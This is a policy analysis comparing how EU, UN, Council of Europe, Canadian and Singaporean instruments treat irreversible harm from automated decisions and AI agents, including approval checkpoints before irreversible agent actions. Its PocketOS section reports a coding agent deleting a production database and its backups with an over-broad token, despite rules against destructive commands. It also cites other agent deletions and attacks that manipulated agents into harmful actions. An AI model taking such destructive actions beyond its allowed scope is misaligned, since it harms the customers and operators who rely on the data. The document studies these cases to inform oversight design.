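Ongoing harm explains the order of the deadlines better than permanence does. Death is as permanent as anything on the list, yet companies have ten days to report it, whereas a failed power grid or water supply goes on causing harm while the authorities wait to hear about it. The two-day deadline is also hard to apply. A company has to report if it suspects that its model caused the disruption, but the Code makes no similar allowance for suspecting that a disruption is irreversible. Two days after a blackout, engineers may not know whether the damage is permanent or will take a long time to repair, though a cautious company would report it anyway.

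A company can close an incident as "resolved" once it has taken measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to deal with the systemic risk, even if those measures don't restore what was lost.

### Irremediable harm and HUDERIA

Human rights bodies approached the same problem through remedies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out what states and companies should do to prevent and repair abuses. The commentary on Principle 14 defines the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale means how grave the impact is, and scope means how many people it affects. The UN human rights office's 2012 interpretive guide explains irremediable character as any limit on the ability to restore people to a situation at least the same as, or equivalent to, their situation before the impact.

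The word "equivalent" makes clear, as UNESCO did not, that a similar flat would count as restoration for the evicted claimant, but repayment of the missed benefit alone would not.

According to the guide, an impact can be severe on any one of these grounds, so a company can't dismiss a permanent injury just because only one worker was hurt. The guide also gives severity more weight than probability, so a grave harm shouldn't be given low priority because it is unlikely.

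Principle 24 adds that a company that can't address every impact at once should start with the most severe, or with those that delay would make irremediable. This is closer to the economists' argument than anything in the AI Act. A modest harm can take priority over a graver one if the company can still prevent the modest harm this week but not next month.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, brought these ideas into AI policy. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to have measures that take account of the severity and probability of harm. In November 2024 the Council's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

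A HUDERIA assessment begins with the system's context, including whether AI is a suitable solution. The assessors consult people the system may affect, estimate the risks, and plan how to reduce them and provide remedies. They judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, probability and reversibility. Scale and scope come from the Guiding Principles, where the counterpart of reversibility is "irremediable character".

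The change of word could matter because judging whether a harm is *remediable* requires an assessor to consider what would put the victim in an equivalent position, while an assessor judging whether a decision is *reversible* may consider only whether an official can cancel it. HUDERIA's roots in human rights law favour asking about remedy, but a busy public agency could easily check only whether the decision can be cancelled.

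HUDERIA also ranks probability equally with the other three considerations, although the UN guide ranks it below severity. Because HUDERIA prescribes no single formula, one agency might reject a project over any irreversible harm while another gives the harm less weight if it is unlikely. Assessors must then make a plan, and they may recommend human approval, a slower rollout, better appeals or abandoning the project. Consulting affected people is probably the method's best feature for judging reversibility, since they know things the designers don't, such as what three months without income would do to them.

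### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the Omnibus did not change it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

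Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. In practice, a human often reviews the decision after it is made rather than approving it beforehand.

Reversibility is not part of the Article 22 test, so a significant effect is covered even if it can be fully reversed, and a trivial one is excluded even if it can't. Duration can still matter when judging significance. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which the European Data Protection Board later endorsed, list a "prolonged or permanent impact" as one sign that a decision is significant, along with strong effects on a person's circumstances, and exclusion or discrimination. Permanence is therefore neither necessary nor always enough.

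Organisations can avoid Article 22 by giving a person real influence over the result. The Court of Justice narrowed this route in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan, so having a clerk approve whatever the score implies doesn't take the process outside the rule.

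The same system can fall under both the EU's AI Act and the GDPR. For software that screens and ranks job applicants, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists Article 22 of the GDPR alongside the AI Act's high-risk category. The AI Act's duties depend on the system's intended use, and having a human make the final decision doesn't by itself remove them. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how the organisation made a particular decision about a particular person.

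### A refused study place

Suppose a public university receives 5,000 applications for 500 places on a nursing degree. An AI system scores each applicant and automatically refuses everyone below a cut-off. It treats 1 as the worst mark in German school grades, when it is the best. Of the 400 applicants with German grades, 40 deserved a place, and the system refuses all 40 on 10 June. Successful applicants must accept a place by 15 July, and teaching starts on 1 October.

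In June the university can correct the error by running the ranking again. After 15 July it has to create extra places or withdraw accepted ones. Once the course is well under way, it can offer only a place for the following year, so the applicant loses a year.

| Instrument | Role of reversibility | Who judges | Duty | Result for a wrongly refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, paragraph 26 | Trigger for a human decision | Not specified | A person makes the final decision | A person should decide, if the university understood that a refusal might cost a year |
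| AI Act, Article 7 | One of eleven criteria for changing the list | The Commission | Weigh it before adding or removing a use | No fresh test, because admissions are already listed |
| AI Act, Article 14 | None directly | Provider and university | Make effective oversight possible | Someone must be able to override the refusal, but nobody has to approve it |
| Code of Practice | Contributing feature of systemic risk | The model's provider | Assess and reduce the risk | Almost certainly not covered |
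| UN Guiding Principles | Part of severity, and a reason to act quickly | The company | Deal first with severe harm and harm that delay would make irremediable | The software company should fix the fault before 15 July |
| HUDERIA | One of four considerations | Assessors, after consultation | Plan to reduce the risk | A person might check foreign grades before refusals go out |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None directly | University, then regulators and courts | Have a legal ground for the automated decision and provide safeguards | The applicant can usually ask a person to reconsider |

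As worded, UNESCO's rule fits the case best, but whether it applies depends on what the university understood in advance. Its managers may have thought a refusal was reversible because applicants can try again next year, although even those who then get a place have lost a year.

Under the AI Act, the university would have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and appoint people to oversee it. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that people can ask for an explanation of high-risk decisions, so applicants could ask for one. The university probably couldn't claim an exemption, because the system scores people from their personal data. These requirements don't guarantee that anyone reads the 40 files. An overseer who watched only the overall refusal rate would see the expected 4,500 refusals for 500 places.

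The Code would almost certainly not apply even if the university had built its system on one of the most advanced models. Misreading a grade is not a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and an error affecting 40 nursing students would not significantly affect the EU market. If the refusals amounted to unlawful discrimination and the model had caused them, the model's provider might have to report a serious incident within fifteen days.

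HUDERIA's result depends on which applicants the assessors count. The probability of a wrongful refusal is 0.8% across all 5,000 applicants, 10% among those with German grades, and 100% among those with German grades who deserved a place. An assessor who used only the first figure could call the harm unlikely and not examine it further. Reversibility also depends on the date. The same refusal is very easy to correct in June but partly permanent by the following spring.

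The GDPR is the only binding law in the table that already lets the applicant ask for a person to intervene. The data protection authorities' guidelines give university admissions as an example of a significant decision, so Article 22 should apply. If the applicant asks for human intervention on 10 June, the university must normally respond by 10 July, which would be just in time. But the GDPR allows two more months if the request is complex or the university has many requests to handle, as it might in admissions season. It could then lawfully reply on 10 September, eight weeks after the other applicants had accepted the places.

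## Canada's scored threshold

Canada's federal government has set a numerical cut-off, which drafters in Europe and at the United Nations mostly avoided. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must score an automated system before using it, and above a certain score a human must make the final decision. Reversibility contributes to the score, but much less than the directive's description of its levels suggests.

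The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee in charge of the government's spending and administration, and the Secretariat is its civil service arm. The directive binds most federal departments even though it isn't a statute, and the Treasury Board can impose consequences on those that ignore it.

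Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as those on benefits or permits. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also covers systems that only support a decision, so a department can't avoid it by having an official make the final decision.

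The Canadian government has revised the directive repeatedly, most recently on 24 June 2025 after a fourth review. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, those amendments made senior officials more accountable, strengthened testing and monitoring, and added more detailed questions to the scoring tool.

### From questionnaire to safeguards

The scoring tool is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the May 2026 version, in which a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry the most points (55), followed by those about the impact of the decision (52), the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, are about what the department has done to reduce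 the risks.

The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and must publish the second result. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards. The table combines the current percentage bands with the typical effects and safeguards in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

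| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may decide | Outside experts consulted | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system alone | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system alone | At least one | None |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision | At least one | The department's deputy head |
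| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision | At least two | The Treasury Board |

The draft amendments in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. They also proposed that people review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness at those levels, and that at Levels I and II people check the system's quality and be able to override it. The May 2026 page still lists human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

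The published bands leave small gaps. Scores of 85 points (50.3%) and 86 points (50.9%), for example, fall outside every band. If the tool rounds to the nearest whole number, a system scoring 85 is allowed to decide alone, but one scoring 86 is not.

### A system that scores 90

Suppose a department builds a system to decide disability claims, and the system scores 90 out of 169 points on the risk questions. That is 53.3%, which puts the system at Level III, so a human must make the final decision on every claim.

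The department then answers the questions about reducing risk. If it earns at least 80% of the 77 points (62 or more), it may deduct 15% from its risk score. The 90 points become 76.5, or 45.3% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. A human no longer has to make the decision, although a wrongly refused claimant would suffer the same harm as before.

The same thing happens to any system with a risk score from 87 to 99. The deduction is also all or nothing. The department gets no deduction if it scores 61 points for its precautions, but 13.5 points off if it scores 62. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still qualify for the deduction. A system with strong precautions stays at Level IV only if its risk score is at least about 90% of the maximum.

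There is a reasonable argument for some deduction, since departments have more reason to test their data and keep proper records if doing so lowers their score, and a well-tested system should make fewer mistakes. But most of the precautions make harm less likely or easier to trace without making it easier to undo. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists audit trails, version logs and the removal of names from personal data. It also lists a process for challenging decisions, which is relevant to reversal but is only one item among many.

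At the design stage, departments answer these questions in the future tense, for example about whether the audit trail will record every decision. They can therefore receive a provisional deduction based on promises. The second assessment is supposed to catch unkept promises by checking the answers against the system they built.

### What the reversibility question is worth

The 2025 questionnaire includes the question "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?" The possible answers are "reversible", "likely reversible", "difficult to reverse" and "irreversible". A separate question covers how long the impacts could last, from brief to perpetual, and the department explains both answers in one text box.

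The question concerns the impacts of a decision, not whether an official can cancel it, so an agency that wrongly stopped a claimant's benefit would have to take into account any eviction that resulted.

The developers code a fixed number of points into each answer option, as a public copy of the source code, *aia eia js*, shows. In published assessments, the answer "reversible" scores 1 point. If each step up the scale adds one more point, "irreversible" scores 4, and the question can change the result by at most 3 points out of 169, or 1.8 percentage points. Each level spans about 42 points. The 90-point system would still be at Level III with 87 points, so before any deduction its level doesn't depend on whether its effects are permanent.

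The answer about reversibility matters only for systems close to a boundary between levels. A system with reversible effects and 84 points scores 49.7%, which puts it at Level II. If its effects were irreversible, it would have 87 points and reach Level III. Even if "irreversible" were worth 10 points, the answer could move the result by only 5.3 percentage points, about a fifth of a level.

Even together, the impact questions can't trigger the requirement for a human decision. A system that scored all 52 points on them and none elsewhere would be at 30.8%, which is Level II. A human would have to decide only if the system scored about 35 more points in other areas, for instance because it uses sensitive data or an algorithm that is hard to explain.

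The table of levels therefore describes what usually happens at each level and doesn't set a condition. The 2023 directive states only that Level IV decisions "will often lead to" irreversible and perpetual impacts. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* made the stronger claim that reversibility and expected duration were what distinguished the levels. The May 2026 page lists them alongside the system's operating context and the risks of its data, which is a more accurate account of how the score works.

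### When the department doesn't know

If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Secretariat instructs it to choose the option with the lowest score. For the reversibility question, that option is "reversible", which scores 1 point. A department that doesn't know whether it can repair its mistakes therefore gets the same score as one that has studied the matter and found that it can repair all of them.

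There are practical reasons for such an instruction. A team that fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase can't know everything, and if every gap counted as the worst case, almost any new project might start at a high level. The team also has to answer again before launch, and it can use the text box to say that it is unsure.

But the option argument supports the opposite default, since it makes uncertainty a reason for more caution. The drafters could also have let departments record their uncertainty about reversibility. The 2025 questionnaire has no option for this, although it has an "unsure" option for whether the training data are representative and for whether they are biased, and an "unknown" option for the proportion of clients the system will affect.

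Treating one unknown answer as the lowest option lowers the score by at most a few points, but a team that can't answer one question often can't answer others. If it can't tell whether a mistake would be reversible, it may not know how long the effects would last or what they would do to someone's health or income. The 2025 questionnaire has seven such questions in a row, on reversibility, duration, rights, dignity and privacy, health, economic interests, and the environment. If each runs from 1 to 4 points, a team that chose the lowest option for all seven could understate its score by 21 points, or half the width of a level. With that error, a system that should score 100 points and be placed in Level III would score 79 and be placed in Level II.

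An outside expert might notice the problem, but the 2023 text requires outside review only from Level II up. A department that reaches Level I by choosing low answers therefore doesn't have to show those answers to an expert.

### Two employment insurance systems

Canada's employment insurance programme pays people who have lost their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, officers recalculate the benefit, and a large backlog had built up. The department in charge built a machine learning model to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so it could close the cases where it expected no change.

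In the first of two published assessments, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, Employment and Social Development Canada answered that the impacts were reversible and brief, because the claims were old and inactive and the decision would not affect current or future claims. This is a reason to expect little further harm, but a mistake may still go uncorrected, because nobody is likely to reopen a closed file on an inactive claim.

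The department did consider the worst case, in which the model closes the file of someone who was entitled to more money. It estimated a median loss of $300 and an average loss of $900. It also reported that about 10% of recalculations would change the benefit and that the model identified "no change" claims with 90% accuracy. If that means 90% of its "no change" predictions were right, a program that labelled every claim "no change" would do about as well. The figure doesn't measure how many underpaid claimants the model missed.

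The system scored 27 points, which put it at Level II. The department therefore needed an outside review and a public notice, but the system could decide without direct human involvement.

Employment and Social Development Canada's second assessment, also titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a very similar model for terminated or dormant claims. The department again chose "reversible" and "brief". It explained this by writing that the model would reduce the backlog and let officers concentrate on more important cases, which has nothing to do with reversibility. It used the same paragraph to explain the effects on rights, and again to explain the effects on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy.

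The form contained better reasons elsewhere. Staff would check random samples of the "no change" claims by hand, and an officer would recalculate any claim if the client asked about it. These measures allow some mistakes to be corrected, but a client who doesn't know they were underpaid has no reason to ask.

This system scored 30 points, three more than the first, but was at Level I because the maximum had changed between the two assessments. A score of 30 is 23.8% of the 126 points on the earlier tool page, while a score of 27 exceeds 25% only if the maximum is below 108. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that has studied the Canadian process, also reports that the Secretariat adjusted the scoring over the years. An impact level therefore means little unless the reader knows which version of the questionnaire produced it.

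One answer kept the second system at the lower level. In the first assessment, the department reported that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny, which added 3 points. In the second, which the same official completed for the same insurance programme, the answer was no. With those 3 points, the second system would have scored 33 points, or 26.2%, and the department would have needed an outside expert and a notice to claimants. The form includes no explanation for the change, though public scrutiny may have faded between the two assessments.

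The second assessment also shows that permanent harm has a limited effect on the score. The department gave the lowest answer to all seven questions about effects. The highest answers would have described impacts that were irreversible, perpetual and very high for people's rights, dignity, health and income and for the environment. At one point per step, they would have raised the total to 51 out of 126, or 40.5%. The system would have been at Level II and could still have closed files by itself. A real system with such effects would probably have scored more on other questions too, for example on whether the stakes were very high. But connecting the system to other IT systems added 4 points on the same form, more than the difference between a reversible effect and an irreversible one.

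### Strengths and faults of a score

The Canadian method settles some matters that UNESCO left open, including who must judge whether effects are hard to reverse. A senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for the assessment. Every department answers the same questions and can find out before launch whether a human will have to make the decision.

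Publication may be the method's greatest strength. Because the department published the two employment insurance assessments, anyone can compare them and see that the reasons don't support the answers. Departments also update what they publish. On the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, the border agency's assessment of a smartphone app for reporting at the border dates from November 2024, and the agency modified the record in February 2026.

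Compliance was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* repeated a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The article also reported that the communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey thought a questionnaire might be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the score left room for interpretation. The employment insurance forms support both criticisms.

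Self-assessment is part of the problem, because the department that wants to clear a backlog also judges how harmful its solution might be. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that assessments improve when lawyers and subject specialists work on them with IT staff, who often completed the early ones. Such a team is more likely to know what happens to a person after a refusal. But it still works for the department, and it has to give one answer for everyone the system affects, including claimants with savings and those who would lose their homes.

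Adding up the points helps find systems that combine many moderate risks, none of which on its own would justify requiring a human decision. But even if every answer is honest, it also lets low scores for data and technology offset a grave and permanent effect. The UN's guide to business and human rights avoids this by treating an impact as severe if it is severe on any one ground.

The Secretariat could keep the score and add a minimum, such as placing a system at Level III, whatever its total, if its effects are difficult to reverse and also high in at least one area. Requiring both conditions would keep trivial permanent effects from triggering the minimum. But a single answer would then decide whether the department had to pay for human decisions, giving officials a stronger reason to choose "likely reversible". The minimum would work only if someone outside the department checked that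 answer at every level.

Neither change would help much with effects on society. The 2023 directive refers to the rights, health and economic interests of "individuals or communities", but the 2025 questions on those subjects mention only individuals. Suppose the employment insurance model wrongly closed 1% of the roughly 300,000 recalculations that arise each year, and each error led to the average loss of $900. Claimants would lose $2.7 million a year in total, but each loss would be as small as before, so the answers on the form would not have to change.

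Departments also score each system separately. Nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum, but no score covers the combined effect of its systems. AIGS Canada, an AI safety group, asked for continuous monitoring, scenario planning, and formal safety cases like those in nuclear power and aviation in its submission to the fourth review, *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Monitoring and scenario planning could pick up changes that a questionnaire about one system misses.

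Two of the 2025 questions do look beyond the individual client. One is about major effects on the number or roles of staff. The other is about whether the department has a non-automated alternative ready in case the system is unavailable for a long time, and so whether it could reverse the automation itself. A department can easily answer yes to the second question on the first day, while the officers who used to do the work are still there. It must review its assessment on a schedule and could change the answer then, if someone checks whether those officers can still do the job.

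## Approval before AI agents take actions that cannot be undone

Canada's questionnaire gives one score to a whole system, which suits a system that makes the same kind of decision every day. An AI agent is harder to score because the steps it takes can differ greatly. In one afternoon it may read a file, move a meeting, pay an invoice and delete a database. Some organisations therefore apply the irreversibility trigger to individual actions. The agent works alone until it reaches an action that would be hard to undo, and a person then decides whether to allow it.

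Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends such checkpoints in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The framework is non-binding guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

### From a list of tools to a decision

An agent acts through tools, which are functions that its developers let it call, such as "send email" or "delete record". The organisation using the agent first lists these tools and removes any that the agent doesn't need. It then classifies each possible action by how hard its effects would be to undo. When the agent proposes an action, a program checks its class. If the action is easy to undo, it runs. If it is hard to undo, the program holds it and shows a person the proposed action and its expected effects. The person then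 approves it, refuses it or changes the plan.

The program that holds an action for approval has to run outside the AI model. Nannini and colleagues point out that the model may not follow an instruction such as "do not delete files". A tool that can't delete files restricts the model whether or not it follows the instruction.

IMDA treats reversibility as one of five factors that determine how much harm an agent could do. The others are the field it works in, its access to sensitive data, its access to outside systems, and the range of its actions. An agent can reschedule a meeting after an error, but it can't take back an email it has sent to outsiders.

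According to IMDA, a change may also be hard to reverse if it triggers "downstream obligations" such as a contract or a sale. Suppose an agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50. Until the supplier accepts the order, an employee can fix the mistake in seconds by editing the number in the company's database. After that, the number is just as easy to edit, but the company owes money for 500 chairs. An assessor who looked only at the database would miss when the order became much harder to reverse.

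IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also suggests approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and for anything the user specifies. Any one of these grounds is enough, so, unlike in Canada, a low score elsewhere can't cancel out a permanent effect. Taken literally, though, the recommendation would also cover every email, however trivial.

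An approval request should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs. A yes or no is enough for a simple action, but IMDA suggests that people edit complicated plans and give written reasons for high-risk decisions. If nobody can be reached, or the agent attempts something new that no policy covers, the default should be to refuse the action.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

The framework includes a case from Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored every type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

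| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | The agent, after the user confirms |
| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Corrections to links between programs | The agent, after an engineer approves its proposed fix |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | People only |

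These percentages describe how Dayos divided the work. They don't measure how often the agent made mistakes, how often engineers refused its proposals, or how many bad proposals they approved. They are also percentages of tickets, so they don't measure what proportion of the agent's individual actions was irreversible. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but that figure excludes the cost of any errors.

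The "fully reversible" label is also questionable for access requests. If the agent lets the wrong employee into the payroll files, an engineer can withdraw the access, but the employee may already have read the salaries. Dayos has a reviewer audit a sample of Tier 1 cases biweekly, which may be too late for such a mistake. The company puts "permission modifications" in Tier 3, so a ticket's tier depends on whether someone classifies it as a routine access request or a change of permissions.

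### Why the class depends on the circumstances

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for agents' actions: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. They class changes to access and credentials as hard to recover, and say a person should approve each action in that class. Dayos automates some of the same changes.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, the agent must have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The same action can meet these conditions in one setting but not in another.

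| Action | Easier to undo if | Hard or impossible to undo if |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | A complete, separate backup exists | The backup is old, or disappears with the file |
| Sending an email | The message is still waiting to go out | The recipient has it |
| Signing a contract | Either side may cancel free of charge | The other side has already spent money because of it |
| Disclosing a secret | It is a password that the owner can change before anyone uses it | It is a medical diagnosis |

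Whether a password leak can be undone depends on what counts as restoration. Nobody can make the old password secret again, but its owner can replace it with a new one that does the same job, which isn't possible with a leaked diagnosis.

Even a perfect backup may not be enough. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it afterwards, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time. Merging the versions instead kept that work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, the merge method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. Someone who loses work when an agent's change is undone is in much the same position as the new tenant who would have to leave so that the evicted claimant could return.

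Whether an action is reversible can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Opening a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read confidential data could leak it in the request for the page. Waghmare and Sufi's program reclassifies such requests as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the organisation has approved the destination in advance.

People who apply the same classes can still disagree. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample. Of Sufi's 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so the review doesn't measure agreement between independent people or establish which labels were right. But some differences came from questions that any organisation would have to settle, such as whether to assume that an outsider has seen a change.

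Developers can also attach hints to their tools to indicate, for example, that a tool only reads data or may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own labels for 481 tools. An organisation that relied on the hints would have let 20 tools run without the human approval that the labels required, and would have required approval for 41 tools that the labels let run.

### The PocketOS deletion

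On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The database held the live data that customers depended on. According to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was working on the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, but had an access token with much broader powers. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

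The backups were on the same volume and were deleted with it. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and that Railway's interface had no confirmation step. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reports that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but that deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. A person using the dashboard could therefore easily undo a deletion that appeared permanent when an agent made it. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

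The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't strictly cover it, but the agent later described the deletion as a violation. Nothing outside the model enforced the rule.

An approval step might have prevented the loss, but only if the request had contained the right facts. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If the agent had written the request, it would probably have repeated the guess, and a busy engineer might well have approved the deletion of what appeared to be a test volume. Railway's system could have warned that the volume held live data and its backups. Wherever possible, the description in an approval request should therefore come from the system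 that holds the data.

Railway delays permanent deletion for 48 hours, during which a reviewer can still restore the data. This achieves much of what an approval step would, without interrupting anyone. It works well for a live database, because customers complain as soon as it disappears, but it would help less with an archive that nobody opens until the annual audit.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July 2026 another agent mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server, destroying months of work. Press reports can't show how often such losses happen, because a company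 is unlikely to publicise a deletion that it repaired in five minutes.

### How common irreversible actions are

The best available figure comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

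Claude made the classifications behind both figures, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. That figure also covers all the calls, so it doesn't measure how often a person was involved in the irreversible ones. Some of the actions were probably simulations. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and long series of file edits lower the irreversible share.

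The researchers also looked at each call separately, so they couldn't measure how many tasks include an irreversible step. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and spread at random, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain tasks, which would lower that figure, but a large share of long tasks could still include one.

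Under Waghmare and Sufi's labels, 115 of the 536 tools (21.5%) are in the irreversible class, a much higher share. The two results are compatible because an agent may have a tool for sending messages but use it only once for every hundred files it reads.

A trigger limited to irreversible actions would therefore rarely stop agents, if those actions could be identified reliably. *CAPSafe* (2026) tests the related ability of AI models to tell safe from unsafe actions by robots and other agents with physical bodies. A Gemini model caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but allowed only 77.3% of the safe ones. Qwen3-32B caught fewer of the unsafe actions (91.8%) but allowed more of the safe ones (93.4%).

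These rates are for detecting unsafe actions, not irreversible ones, but they illustrate the difficulty of detecting something rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 80 are irreversible. A detector with Gemini's rates would catch 79 of the irreversible actions and also stop 2,252 others. One with Qwen's rates would catch 73 and stop 655 others. In both cases, at least nine out of ten approval requests would be unnecessary.

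Fixed rules for known tools avoid part of this problem, since no model is needed to judge that "read file" changes nothing. General tools such as a command line are harder, because an agent can use them to do almost anything. Tencent's coding agent, another case in Singapore's framework, asks before running commands, but a user can approve a command permanently. To limit the danger, the program monitors for suspicious variations of approved commands and asks again when it finds one.

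### When later review is insufficient

Nannini and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act can require intervention before an irreversible action, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and later review can't repair permanent harm. They conclude that later review alone can be "structurally insufficient" for actions such as making payments, emailing third parties or changing a production database.

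The argument holds only if the provider's risk assessment finds that irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the agent may act first and a person may check later, because Article 14 requires only appropriate and proportionate measures. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, and Nannini and colleagues don't class ordinary coding agents as high-risk. PocketOS would probably have had no legal duty to require approval, even though it lost its whole database.

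*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on broader grounds. It argues that oversight that reacts to an agent's behaviour has structural limits, and that oversight planned in advance can satisfy Article 14. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) casts more doubt on Article 14 itself, which assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to stop or reverse its actions. With prior approval, an action that the approver refuses never has to be reversed. But the approver still has to understand what the agent is proposing, which may be the harder requirement to meet.

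Nannini and colleagues suggest that when an agent's action is held for approval, only the steps that depend on it should wait, and the system should reassess those steps once the person has decided. For example, an agent waiting for permission to pay a supplier could continue to sort other invoices. This would reduce the pressure on companies to drop approval steps because they are slow.

### The cost of asking

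Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often approval policies would interrupt an agent by applying several such policies to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their main policy required a person's approval for every action that was compensable, hard to recover or irreversible. Over 1,209 ordinary tasks with 8,761 tool calls, it would have interrupted the agent 1,904 times, or on more than one call in five. Of the 770 tasks the agent had completed successfully, only 119 would have run without interruption.

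A policy that asked for approval less often would have missed more harmful actions. In 29 other runs, an attacker had successfully manipulated the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The main policy would have asked for approval before that action in all 29 runs. A policy limited to high-severity actions would have asked 43% less often in the ordinary tasks, but would have asked before the harmful action in only nine of the 29 runs. These samples are small and selected, and a person asked for approval might still have allowed the action.

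Saving a copy before each change made only one of the 1,904 approval requests in this data unnecessary, because few of the actions were simple changes to private files.

A system could also refuse risky actions without asking anyone, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tried. Their program searches for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action. It scores each step from 0 to 1, with a lower score if the step only compensates for the change and 0 if the effect is irreversible. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

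score(undo sequence) = min(scores of its steps).

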